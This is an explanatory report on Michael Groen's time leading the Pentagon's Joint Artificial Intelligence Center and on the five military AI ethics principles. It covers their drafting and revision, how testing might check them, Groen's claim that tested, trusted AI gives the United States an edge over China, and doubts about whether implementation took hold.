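# Michael Groen on the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and responsible AI as an advantage

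## The five principles and Groen's role

Michael Groen is a retired US Marine Corps lieutenant general who directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's central AI office, from October 2020 until a new office absorbed it in 2022. The JAIC's jobs included putting into practice five ethical principles for military AI, which require the Pentagon's systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Groen argued that the principles, and the testing they require, help the United States rather than slow it down in its competition with China. Pentagon policy has put speed first since January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a push for rapid adoption across the whole workforce.

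An outside advisory board, not Groen, drafted the principles, and his predecessor at the JAIC presented them to the press seven months before Groen took the job.

### The JAIC and the Defense Innovation Board

The Defense Innovation Board advises the Pentagon's leaders and draws its members from business, universities and nonprofit groups. According to GovAI's *JAIC*, a note on the center's founding, the Board urged the Pentagon in October 2016 to set up a central, well-funded organization for applied AI research. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memorandum creating the JAIC on 27 June 2018.

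The JAIC answered to Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, Deasy (2018) told a House subcommittee that the JAIC would get working AI to the forces in the near term and leave long-range research to others. Its first projects included forecasting helicopter repairs, speeding up disaster relief and spotting intruders on military networks. The JAIC would coordinate every Pentagon AI project above $15 million but would not control the money or execution of projects that belonged to the Army, the Navy or other branches. So the office that later took charge of the ethical principles initially had to rely mainly on persuasion.

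In July 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for AI. The study took 15 months. According to the Board's *AI Principles*, more than 100 experts contributed, and the roundtables included human rights lawyers, arms control activists and retired four-star generals. The public submitted almost 200 pages of comments. The supporting document to *AI Principles* also describes a session in which more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined the draft. The Board approved its text on 31 October 2019, as Inside Defense reported.

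Because the Board only advises, its text had no force until Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted an edited version. The Department of Defense announced the adoption on 24 February 2020 in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The principles cover both combat and noncombat uses, and the announcement made the JAIC the focal point for carrying them out. They add to the Constitution, the law of war and the other rules that already bind US forces. According to the department, the Board's members meant the principles only for new questions that those rules might miss.

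The Board thought of AI ethics largely as good engineering. It pointed out that civil and chemical engineers built their ethical cultures by holding one another to technical excellence, and it wanted the same for AI. It also wrote that any military advantage won at the expense of democratic values would be "self-defeating". Groen later made a similar case on both points.

### What the principles ask of one system

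*Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) describes Project Maven as a Pentagon program that uses algorithms to pick out possible military targets in masses of video. In a hypothetical example of this kind of system, software scans drone video and draws a box around every vehicle it detects. An analyst reviews the boxes and passes some of them to a commander, who might order a strike.

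The *responsible* principle requires Pentagon personnel to use appropriate judgment and care, and to remain answerable for developing, deploying and using AI. For the drone software, that means an identifiable official answers for the decision to field it, the analyst can reject any box, and the commander cannot blame a bad strike on the program. The Defense Innovation Board reasoned that AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency, so responsibility has to rest with people. It described layers of responsibility, from the people who design, buy and test a system, to those who use it in combat, to the investigations and state liability that follow a wrongful act. A commander's choice also has to be informed. If nobody has told her that the software confuses buses with troop carriers, it is hard to hold her responsible for relying on it. The Board left open how much judgment is "appropriate,"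 saying that the right amount varies with the weapon, the setting and the mission.

The *equitable* principle commits the Pentagon to deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. If the developers trained the vehicle software mostly on footage from one country, it might mistake farm trucks elsewhere for military ones, and local farmers would suffer from the errors. The developers would have to look for this bias and reduce it. The Board avoided the more common word "fair" because the US military does not want fair fights. It also held that some bias is desirable, since a targeting system should favor finding enemy fighters and avoiding harm to civilians. The Board expected this principle to matter more outside combat, for instance in promotion software that learns from skewed personnel records.

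AI is *traceable* if the relevant personnel understand it well enough and an auditor can examine its methods, data sources and documentation. The drone software should have a record of where its training footage came from, who labeled the vehicles in it, and which version of the program was running on a given day. The Board recommended "datasheets", standard forms on which the makers of a dataset write down how they collected it and what it is good for. It also suggested logs of who used a system and for what purpose, and reviews after each deployment. It noted that small devices in the field may not have room to store the data needed for such a review.

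Under the *reliable* principle, a system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its service life. The makers of the vehicle software might specify daylight, clear weather, a range of altitudes and a type of terrain. A unit that used it on snow-covered mountains, or to look for people, would be outside the tested use. An update that changed the software's behavior would require new tests.

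Finally, a *governable* system does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and lets people disengage it or shut it down if it misbehaves. If fog makes the picture unlike the training footage, the drone software should warn the analyst and hand the work back. Someone should be able to turn the software off without losing the video feed. The Board considered requiring that people always be able to disable an AI system completely. It decided against this because the military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can recall after a certain point, and a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department".

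### What changed before adoption

Esper's text keeps the Board's five headings and alters the wording under each of them.

| Principle | The Board, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" answer for development, deployment, use and "outcomes" | "DoD personnel" answer for development, deployment and use; "care" joins "judgment" |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias, with no mention of harm |
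| Traceable | "Technical experts" must understand the system | "Relevant personnel" must understand it |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and "robustness" | Test safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown of systems that show "escalatory" or other unintended behavior | Ability to shut down systems that show unintended behavior |

Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, attributed most of the edits to lawyers and said they preserved "the spirit and intent" of the Board's text, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). He pointed out that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts". In the drone example, it would plausibly include the analyst and the commander as well as the programmers.

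Navy Times singled out the loss of "human or automated" as a change that could worry critics of military AI. The loss probably matters less than it seems to, because the Board's phrase already let a machine do the switching off, so neither version guarantees that a person controls the shutdown. Dropping "outcomes" seems more serious. Under the adopted wording, someone is responsible for using the vehicle software, but responsibility for the results has to come from the law of war and the chain of command. Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" also matters, because a system can be effective in good conditions without being robust enough to work in bad ones. Esper's text is stronger in one respect, since it uses "will" where the Board had written "should" throughout.

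### Shanahan's hard part

Shanahan had promised an ethics effort well before the Pentagon adopted the principles, and he hired an AI ethicist to lead it. At the press conference on 24 February 2020, he called the Board's 15 months of work "the easy part". Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles* quotes him as saying that the hard part would be working out where each principle applies throughout the process of building and using AI, from data and algorithms to operator training.

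The Breaking Defense reporter told the two officials that the principles were very vague. Shanahan answered that they were deliberately broad because technology changes and he did not want to "put handcuffs on the department". Detailed guidance would come later, and future contracts would at first carry only non-binding language on ethics. His team had also talked with some of the largest technology companies and found that none had got very far in applying similar principles. According to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), officials promised not to field systems that failed the principles but admitted they still had to settle who would be held responsible at each stage from development to fielding. This was a large gap, since "responsible" is the first of the principles.

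An early version of Groen's argument was already circulating that day. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* quotes Shanahan as predicting that whichever country puts such principles into practice will lead in AI for a long time. He was also thinking of Google, which had pulled out of Project Maven, a program he once ran, after its employees revolted. Shanahan thought things might have gone differently if the principles had existed then and the Pentagon had been open about its aims. He accepted that the principles could slow work down, but said that speed to market is not the Pentagon's top priority, as it sometimes is for technology firms.

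### Groen's career

Groen took over the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) on 1 October 2020. According to his official JAIC biography, *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*, he has an undergraduate degree in engineering and master's degrees in fields that include electrical engineering and applied physics, and he spent much of his career in intelligence. He joined the 1st Marine Division in 2003 and became its intelligence officer the next year. Later he was Director of Marine Corps Intelligence and then, in 2018 and 2019, intelligence director of the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officer. Just before joining the JAIC, he was a deputy chief in the National Security Agency organization that gathers intelligence from computer networks. He had therefore spent years among the people who would use something like the drone software.

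Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in 2021, after the change of administration that January, and kept the JAIC in the lead on implementing them, according to the Department of Defense. In memoranda included in the department's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks later created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), named it the JAIC's successor, and set 1 June 2022 as the target for full operation. C4ISRNET's *AI less about 'killer robots,' more about Pentagon transformation, Groen says* reported in late May that Groen had announced his retirement.

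He has stayed in the debate and has had business ties to the technology industry since he left the service. He joined the advisory firm BGS in September 2022, according to BGS's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen (Ret.)*, and Marine Corps Logistics Command's *Michael Groen (LtGen, US Marine Corps, Ret.)* describes him as working with a range of technology companies. He has also been a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. According to the Atlantic Council's *Michael Groen writes op-ed about US "innovation power" in the Cipher Brief* (2024), an op-ed he published in November 2024 treats over-regulation as a serious risk to American competitiveness. The Atlantic Council also noted another op-ed that month, in which he urged better protection of AI laboratories against Chinese espionage. His support for the Pentagon's principles therefore does not come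 from a general liking for rules.

### What testing can check

Groen's argument relies heavily on *test and evaluation*, the military's term for measuring whether a system works as intended in the conditions where people will use it. The Defense Innovation Board defined testing as measuring a system's characteristics under identified conditions, and evaluation as a reasoned judgment about what the results mean for risk, based on criteria that engineers or users have set.

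A made-up example shows the difference between testing and evaluation. Testers run the vehicle software on footage in which people have already marked 1,000 vehicles. The software finds 920 of them and wrongly draws boxes around 150 other things, so it catches 92% of the vehicles and about 86% of its boxes are right. The testers then split the results by conditions. The software found 780 of 800 vehicles (97.5%) in clear daylight, but only 140 of 200 (70%) at dusk and in haze. Evaluation means deciding what to do about these results. An evaluator might reasonably approve the software for daytime and refuse it for dusk.

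Such tests check reliability most directly. They also help with equity, since testers can compare error rates between regions or between farm trucks and military ones. People still have to decide which differences count as unintended bias. Testers can measure part of governability by feeding the software foggy footage, checking whether it raises a warning, and timing the shutdown, but no test can cover every unintended consequence in advance.

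Traceability requires something more like an audit. An inspector can confirm that the records exist and are complete, but whether an analyst's understanding is "appropriate" remains a matter of opinion. Responsibility mostly cannot be measured. A trial could show how often analysts catch the software's mistakes, or whether they approve its boxes without looking, but not who should be held responsible for a strike on a farm truck.

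Even reliability is harder to test in AI than in a truck or a rifle. The Defense Innovation Board warned that traditional methods are insufficient for some machine learning systems, especially those that keep learning after deployment, partly because it can be very hard to define the conditions a system will meet. When software makes predictions, there may be no known right answer to check them against. Where several AI systems interact, the Board thought adequate testing "may in fact be impossible". It asked the Pentagon to develop better test methods and benchmarks, and to match scrutiny to the stakes. More than five years later, Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, judged that the Pentagon still lacked tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be.

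## Groen's case that ethics and testing help the United States compete

Groen made his case mostly in talks and press briefings during 2021. His case was that the ethical principles do not slow the United States down and that they give it an edge over authoritarian rivals, above all China. He argued for the first claim directly. He made only a few short remarks about the second, and much of that claim is other people's inference.

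### From an ethical baseline to use in the field

Groen called the principles an "ethical baseline". In March 2021 he spoke to the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group for defense contractors. According to Defense One's *China Is 'Danger Close' to US in AI Race*, he rejected the suggestion that ethical guidelines were slowing the development and deployment of AI. That is the reporter's paraphrase, but the article quotes his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

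1. The Pentagon starts from an ethical baseline and tests its systems accordingly.
2. The tests make sure that a system works, that it works in the places where forces will use it, and that it works alongside other systems.
3. Commanders come to trust systems that have passed such tests.
4. If commanders do not trust an AI system, "it won't be used".

He gave a shorter version at a Pentagon briefing on 9 April 2021. He appeared with Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who helped lead the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress had set up. In Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Groen calls the baseline "rock solid" and says it drives the Pentagon's testing, its policy and, in the end, its trust in AI. He also mentions verification, which checks whether the builders followed the specification, and validation, which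 checks whether the result does what its users need.

In the drone example, a commander who has seen the test results knows when to be wary of the boxes. Without those results, the commander has to guess and may well leave the software off.

The ethics principles give the military a reason to check for problems that an ordinary acceptance test might skip, such as whether targeting software makes more mistakes in one region than in another. Armies tested their equipment long before anyone wrote principles for AI, and they need no ethical reason to check that the software finds vehicles. But bias matters to soldiers too, Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, told Defense One. It can break an algorithm, and forces may then abandon a tool that could have been decisive in combat. He said companies tend to build their algorithms on balanced datasets, such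 as cats versus dogs, while a military system may have to find a launcher of which the enemy owns one or two. An enemy could also exploit the bias, so checking for it in cases like these meets both an ethical requirement and a military one.

Whether trust leads to use is harder to judge, because Groen gave several accounts of what was holding AI back. *The Military's Biggest AI Challenge* (Cox, 2020) reports that at a briefing in November 2020, less than two months into the job, he said commanders had to learn that AI was "warfighting business" and not another piece of office technology. That describes a lack of understanding more than a lack of trust. By April 2021 he was saying that the combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as transport, had glimpsed AI in exercises and were eager to have it. In the March talk, he complained about remote bases where flying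 in a hard drive was more efficient than connecting the networks. Testing can increase use only where distrust is the obstacle, and even a well-tested tool would have trouble reaching those bases.

Groen held another briefing on 24 June 2021 with Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's chief of test and evaluation, and Alka Patel, its chief of responsible AI, according to DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Holds News Conference* (2021). Defense Daily reported that he left most AI for specific weapons to the Army, Navy and other services, though the JAIC would make sure they kept to the ethical standards. He thought the most significant use of AI was to help commanders make decisions. Distrust probably matters most for this use, because a commander can ignore advice from software she distrusts, while a pilot has less choice about an algorithm inside the aircraft, like the one that helped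 steer the radar of a U-2 spy plane in December 2020.

### How much testing has to raise use

A hypothetical comparison shows what the argument requires. The Pentagon can field a new tool in one of two ways over 24 months. Tool A arrives at once, without testing, and 20% of units use it. Tool B arrives after six months of testing, and 80% of units use it for the remaining 18 months. Multiplying the share of units by the number of months converts both into months of use by the whole force:

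- Tool A: 0.20 × 24 = 4.8 months
- Tool B: 0.80 × 18 = 14.4 months

Tool B gets three times as much use despite the delay. Tool A would get more use than Tool B only if more than 60% of units used it, since 14.4 ÷ 24 = 0.60. More generally, testing increases total use when it multiplies the share of units using the tool by more than T ÷ (T − d), where T is the whole period and d is the delay. Here that is 24 ÷ 18, so testing has to raise the share by more than a third.

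The answer depends heavily on how long the software stays useful. The table varies only that period and keeps the six months of testing and the 80% for Tool B.

| Period before new software replaces the tool | Tool B's months of full use | Share of units at which Tool A draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.4 | 27% |
| 12 months | 4.8 | 40% |
| 24 months | 14.4 | 60% |
| 48 months | 33.6 | 70% |

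Six months of testing is a long delay for software that goes out of date in nine months. Groen's argument therefore works better for long-lived systems, or where testers can check an update much faster than they checked the original.

The Pentagon could also field the tool at once and test it while the first units are using it. If 20% of units use it for the first six months and 80% use it afterwards, the total is 15.6 months, which is more than waiting would give. Waiting would give a higher total only if early failures put off so many commanders that later use stayed below about 73%.

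These sums include the amount of use but not its value. Software that mistakes buses for troop carriers can do harm whenever someone trusts its output, which is another reason to test. But testing can also reduce use, and should, if it shows that a tool is suitable only for daylight. Groen gave no figure in the April briefing for how much testing increases use. Without one, his argument makes it plausible that testing helps but cannot show that the gain outweighs the delay.

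### Whether ethics gives an edge

At an online event in March 2021, Groen came close to claiming that ethics gave the United States an advantage. He described the ethical baselines that the United States and 13 like-minded countries had adopted, and added, "Our strength is ethical ecosystems," according to Breaking Defense's *Get US 'AI Ready' By 2025* (2021). The context suggests he was thinking of allies as well as commanders. Stephanie Culberson, who led the JAIC's international work, gave the reasoning in a JAIC press release that May, saying that armed forces that want to operate together need a shared ethical framework as well as technical cooperation.

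At the April briefing, Groen listed the ethical baseline among American opportunities, along with university research, small companies and the commercial AI industry "right across the street". But when a reporter asked him how far the United States was ahead of China, he named the universities and small companies and did not mention ethics. He gave much the same answer that fall in Federal News Network's *JAIC driving more AI capabilities to where DoD needs them*. The omission is odd if he considered ethics a major American advantage.

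Groen also did not call ethics a "competitive advantage" in any of these remarks. JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021), a summary of a conference he opened, uses the phrase, but for what Deputy Secretary Hicks thought AI itself would bring to national security.

Work's commission compared the two countries more systematically, and did not include ethics in the comparison. Work told the April briefing that the commission had divided AI into six layers and judged the United States to be ahead in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China in data, applications and integration. One reason he gave for China's lead in data was that it lacks American restrictions on privacy. American values are therefore a disadvantage in at least that layer. Groen conceded something similar in October 2021, when he said that China had a massive advantage in data about its own citizens, but he denied that this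 gave it an advantage on the battlefield.

### Groen's view of China

In his March talk, Groen noted that China aimed to dominate AI by 2030, and that the Pentagon was already drawing up budgets that ran to 2027. He said that to a Marine, this was "danger close", the military term for fire that lands near one's own troops.

Groen made his sharpest moral criticism at the April briefing, where he said that China was selling autonomous systems, with "no ethical baseline", no controls and no transparency, to countries with ugly and little-noticed wars. He did not name the countries or the systems, so the charge is hard to check. He also said that Chinese inventions pass from companies to the military without accountability or transparency.

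But Groen did not think a lack of ethics made China weak. He described the contest as one between the "organizational efficiency" of autocracy and American innovation, and he wanted the United States to become better organized to keep pace.

Nicolas Chaillan, a former colleague of Groen's, resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer in September 2021 and then told the *Financial Times* that the United States had already lost the AI race. The Hill reported that Chaillan, unlike Groen, saw ethics as a hindrance and partly blamed the slow pace on debates about AI ethics and the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the government. Groen replied in Defense One's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* (2021) that nobody could match the US military in tactical innovation, but agreed that the Pentagon's culture had to change. His quoted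 remarks did not address the point about ethics. He could have answered, as Jack Shanahan had, that clear principles might have kept Google on Project Maven.

Chaillan also thought that Chinese companies were investing heavily in AI without regard to ethics. Synced's *China Has Won AI Battle With U.S., Says Ex-Pentagon Software Chief* (2021) noted, however, that two weeks earlier China's Ministry of Science and Technology had published guidelines that aim to build ethics into the whole life cycle of AI. The ministry is civilian, and published guidelines, like the Pentagon's own principles, are weak evidence of what an army does. Defense One made a safer comparison in March 2021, saying that the Pentagon's guidelines were more detailed and restrictive than any list that China's military had made public.

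Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defense experts doubted both the technology's trustworthiness and their own military's ability to develop and test it. These doubts support Groen's view that armies need AI they can trust. But they also weaken the claim that democracies have a particular advantage, because an authoritarian army has practical reasons to test its systems, whatever it thinks about ethics.

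In January 2025 Groen gave a different reason to expect an American advantage. He said in The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A* that AI depends on information flowing between seemingly unrelated fields, and that a closed society impairs this. He argued that people cannot innovate quickly if they have to look over their shoulder to see whether "the party guy" agrees. He saw the same rigidity in China's exercises around Taiwan, where he thought troops rehearsed by rote because they could not improvise.

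This argument is about political openness, and it would hold just as well if the Pentagon had never adopted its five principles. The timing was also unlucky, because Groen gave the interview shortly before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that it said rivaled leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek's success does not refute him, since he had said that China was strong in science but had difficulty applying it. He had also warned Americans against overconfidence, saying that Chinese technology might be "good enough" and pointing out that Huawei dominates global telecommunications without the most advanced chips.

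### Similar arguments from other officials

Work had linked trust to use before Groen did. In a conversation that the think tank CNAS (2020) published six months before Groen took over the JAIC, Work said that military autonomy was "all about operator trust", because it means delegating to a machine. At the April 2021 briefing, he made the case about values more forcefully than Groen did, calling the rivalry with China "as much a values competition as it is a technological competition". His example was the Chinese company Huawei, whose 5G equipment, he said, lets governments watch their own people. On this view, a country that buys another's technology also gets some of its values, so the United States has to offer an alternative.

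Hicks came closest to Groen's own reasoning. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Defense Secretary Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2021), she says that bringing in AI "is about trust" and that responsible AI is the foundation of that trust. She had more people in mind than Groen did. Popular Science's *How do you make AI trustworthy?* quotes her as saying that operators must trust what the systems produce, commanders must trust their legal and ethical foundations, and the American people must trust the values built into them. Test results might persuade an operator or a commander, but they are less likely to settle whether the public accepts what the military does with AI.

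The two defense secretaries of the period emphasized trust less than Groen did. Work recalled at the briefing that Mark Esper thought whoever won the competition in AI would have a battlefield advantage for decades. That is a reason to move quickly, but not in itself a reason to favor ethics. Lloyd Austin, who became secretary in January 2021, said in July of that year that the United States would compete to win but would not cut corners on safety, security or ethics. Austin was promising that the Pentagon could compete while remaining ethical, whereas Groen was trying to explain how ethics would help it compete.

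### Groen's doubts about speed

Groen was less sure that the Pentagon was moving fast enough. In April 2021, a reporter asked him about the JAIC's recent shift from building its own AI products to helping the rest of the Pentagon adopt AI. Groen said the shift had gone fairly well, but he wondered whether it was enough: "sometimes I lay awake at night and say the answer's no". He listed worries about offices that built systems in isolation, data that people could not see across the department, and slow adoption of new technology, but he did not blame ethics or testing.

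Six months later, Groen seemed to recommend going slowly. FedScoop's *JAIC chief wants AI progress to be 'slow and incremental'* reported that the JAIC was fielding AI step by step to build good products and win the trust of senior leaders. An application that worked for one combatant command could then spread to others with similar problems. This fits the two-tool example, in which a slow start leads to wider use. It is still hard to reconcile with his lying awake over the pace, unless he wanted the networks and data in place quickly and the applications introduced with care, which he never quite said.

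By 2025 his emphasis had changed. "We cannot fixate on policy and technology and culture," he told The Cipher Brief, urging the military to fixate on solving problems and applying AI instead. His warning covered technology and culture as much as policy, and he went on to call cultural questions important, so it is hard to read as a rejection of ethics. But the published interview does not mention the ethical principles. That September, Groen (2025) urged the Pentagon in *Reorienting Defense Technology Policy* to make the rapid implementation of technologies such as AI a central pillar of its next defense strategy. In 2021 he had expected testing to persuade commanders to use AI, but in the 2025 interview he emphasized practice, saying that the only way to make progress was "getting reps and sets", even if some early uses were only demonstrations.

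## What the JAIC did, and doubts about whether it worked

Groen inherited most of the staff and tools his argument depended on. When he arrived in October 2020, the JAIC already had an ethics chief, a testing team and a small training program. It also had a poor review from the inspector general, the Pentagon's internal watchdog. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) found that by March of that year the center "had taken few steps" toward a governance framework, which would set direction and standards for the Pentagon's AI. The auditors counted adopting the ethical principles as one of those steps, but they also wanted a standard definition of AI and an accurate way to track AI projects. According to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020),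 the JAIC had missed a March 2020 deadline for the framework, and the Pentagon blacked out the new date in the published audit.

### The work that began before Groen

Alka Patel, then the JAIC's head of AI ethics policy, started with training. When her Responsible AI Champions pilot ended in July 2020, the JAIC reported that 15 people from across the organization had spent nine weeks working through case studies and discussing what the principles meant for their own jobs. The JAIC expected them to teach their colleagues. FedScoop noted that Microsoft had run a similar pilot. "Responsible AI" became the Pentagon's name for its whole effort to put the principles into practice.

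Patel's team also designed a model card, a short standard record that accompanies a piece of trained software. Model cards usually list the software's purpose, training data and performance, so they support the *traceable* principle much as the Defense Innovation Board's datasheets would. In the drone example, an analyst could learn from the card that the developers had trained the software only on daylight footage. According to the JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*, the team tried the card on Project Salus, JAIC software for predicting supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic, and wanted every project to use one eventually. Patel was also developing a harms analysis and a risk assessment. She hoped to build checkpoints for them into the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for developing AI.

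Jane Pinelis ran the testing team. In May 2020 the JAIC said the team tested the algorithm, the whole system and its operation for every JAIC product. The team had just bought a *test harness* for the center's logistics work, which is software that runs a supplier's model on representative data and scores it so that testers can recommend whether to field the model.

None of this bound the Army, the Navy or the other services. The JAIC's director could presumably insist on tests and model cards for the center's own products, but elsewhere Patel's graduates could only try to persuade people. Requirements in contracts were easier to enforce, since a supplier has to deliver what it signs for. In May 2020 the Pentagon awarded an AI contract that MeriTalk described as one of its first attempts to build the principles into a request for proposals. But as Jack Shanahan had warned, such language would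 not be binding at first.

### Hicks's memo

The Department of Defense (2021) issued Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks's memo on Responsible AI on 26 May 2021, almost eight months after Groen took over. Hicks applied the principles to all of the Pentagon's AI, "of any scale", and set out six tenets for the work:

- Governance: clear oversight and accountability, both in the department as a whole and in each of its parts.
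- Warfighter trust: training for users, and testing that includes live monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and policies for managing risk throughout the buying and building of a system.
- Requirements validation: Responsible AI as part of the official list of what a system has to do.
- Ecosystem: cooperation with allies, universities and industry.
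- Workforce: enough people who understand Responsible AI.

Requirements validation probably had the most potential to change a weapon. If the official requirements for the drone software include a warning in fog, the builder has to supply one, and the testers have something definite to check.

Hicks also gave the JAIC's director four tasks to coordinate through a working council of colonels, Navy captains and civilians of similar rank.

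| Task | Who had to act | Due in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Name and train the council | The services and other offices named members; the JAIC trained them | 9 June for names, 9 July at the latest for training |
| Write a strategy and implementation pathway | The council | 24 August for a first version, 23 October for the final one |
| Recommend changes to how the Pentagon buys AI | The council | 23 September |
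| Plan how to develop expert staff | The council | 1 October |

Hicks had authority over everyone the memo addressed, but she mostly ordered plans and recommendations. Groen was to "develop, assess, and report on" progress. The memo did not give him or the council power to stop a project that ignored the principles, and it set no penalty for ignoring them.

Hicks signed the final pathway in June 2022, about eight months late. The CDAO was due to take over fully from the JAIC that month, so Groen's successors were left to carry out most of the plan.

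The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)*, a September 2022 fact sheet, calls the pathway the "overarching guidance" for Responsible AI. The pathway led to the Responsible AI Toolkit, which project teams can use to find where their work falls short of the principles and track improvements. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) says the CDAO described this as a "voluntary process". The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* notes that the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025. That should have helped it in disputes with the services, but teams could still skip the voluntary process without breaking any rule.

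### Suppliers and allies

The JAIC set up Tradewind largely to buy AI faster, including from companies that do not usually work with the Pentagon. Will Roberts, the center's acquisition chief, called it "rapid done right and responsibly" at the June 2021 symposium, the JAIC reported. The center also used Tradewind to ask outside experts for tools and advice on the six tenets. According to the September 2022 fact sheet, it was still identifying when in a purchase reviewers could check a product against the principles. Such reviews could be effective because a buyer can withhold a contract, but they would cover only what the Pentagon bought through Tradewind.

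The AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for military officials from friendly countries, first met in September 2020, just before Groen took over. JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021) lists 16 members, including the United States, after Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined that May. By September 2022 the Pentagon counted 16 nations besides the United States. The members compare policies and share good practices, but this does not oblige any of them to adopt the American principles.

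Groen's remark that 13 like-minded countries had adopted ethical baselines seems too generous. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, found in August that the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical principles for military AI. France and Australia had set out their views in some detail, Britain and Canada had done less, and Germany and the Netherlands were at an early stage. She thought the differences could matter in a war, because an ally with stricter standards might hold back some of its systems, and its partners might then feel they were bearing more of the danger.

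The American example did have some influence. At the event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), Michael Gibson of the British defense ministry said that people should expect "very significant alignment" between Britain's coming approach and the American and NATO principles.

### Turning ethics into numbers

Pinelis described one of the main difficulties in August 2020, when she said that ethical requirements are "very qualitative" and that her team had to translate them into something quantifiable for each product, according to Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team*.

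A hypothetical test of the vehicle software shows why this is hard. Testers show it 1,000 farm trucks from each of two regions and count how many it wrongly marks as military. Then they switch it to a more cautious setting and repeat the test.

| Setting | Errors in region A | Errors in region B | Gap | Ratio | Real military vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 to 1 | 95% |
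| Cautious | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 to 1 | 88% |

The cautious setting halves the gap between the regions, but the software is still three times as likely to mistake a farm truck in region B. It also misses more than twice as many real military vehicles. Whether the developers have "minimized" unintended bias depends on which of these numbers they care about and how many missed vehicles they will accept. Testers can supply the figures, but the principle includes no rule for choosing between them.

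Pinelis (2021), in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, wrote that testers can cover only a fraction of the situations an AI system may face, and that generalizing from their results is "difficult to impossible". She proposed running smaller tests more often and in more varied settings, and designing systems that fail "gracefully". The JAIC was also setting up a purchasing agreement through which any part of the Pentagon could order testing tools and services.

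Her team looked at how people use a system as well as at the software, and its checklist includes both trusting a system too much and trusting it too little. This complicates Groen's argument about trust, because an analyst who accepts every box the software draws in thick haze is using it more but less well.

Pinelis was more willing than Groen to call this work an advantage. She described testing as an opportunity for "asymmetric advantage" and said the Pentagon did not need to be the fastest if it could develop AI "fast enough and better". But she expected that spreading the new methods across the department would take about two more years, and she still listed Responsible AI among the unsolved problems in testing.

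### Projects the JAIC did not run

Defense Daily quoted Groen as saying that most AI for specific systems was "service-developed or service-led", so even perfect tests at the JAIC would have missed most of the Pentagon's AI. Groen wanted the JAIC to hold the services to the ethical standards, but Hicks's memo had given him few means of doing so.

An episode from 2020 suggests that the JAIC's caution only loosely constrained other parts of the Pentagon. Route Fifty reported in August that the Pentagon was unlikely to use AI much beyond speeding up tedious work until it had mastered the ethical side. Pinelis said it would not move in that direction until "we've figured out how we can quantify and test" for the principles. Four months later, the Air Force flew a U-2 with a radar algorithm. One flight is not the same as fielding a weapon, and the Air Force may have tested the algorithm carefully,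 but it evidently did not wait for the JAIC to work out how to test for the principles in general.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to count the Pentagon's AI projects. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives the total as at least 685, which GAO dates to April 2021. The Army had about 232 and the Navy 215, almost two-thirds of the total between them. Most were still in research and development. Only 23 of the Army's projects and about 39 of the Navy's had reached procurement.

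That gave the JAIC an opening, since Patel argued that ethics has to start in the design phase, and most of these projects were still at or near that stage. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that the inventory was incomplete because it excluded classified work, which may well include some of the most sensitive systems. The people in charge of the principles would find it hard to apply them to projects they did not know about. The report also found that the Pentagon had not issued guidance on who was responsible for what when its organizations worked together on AI.

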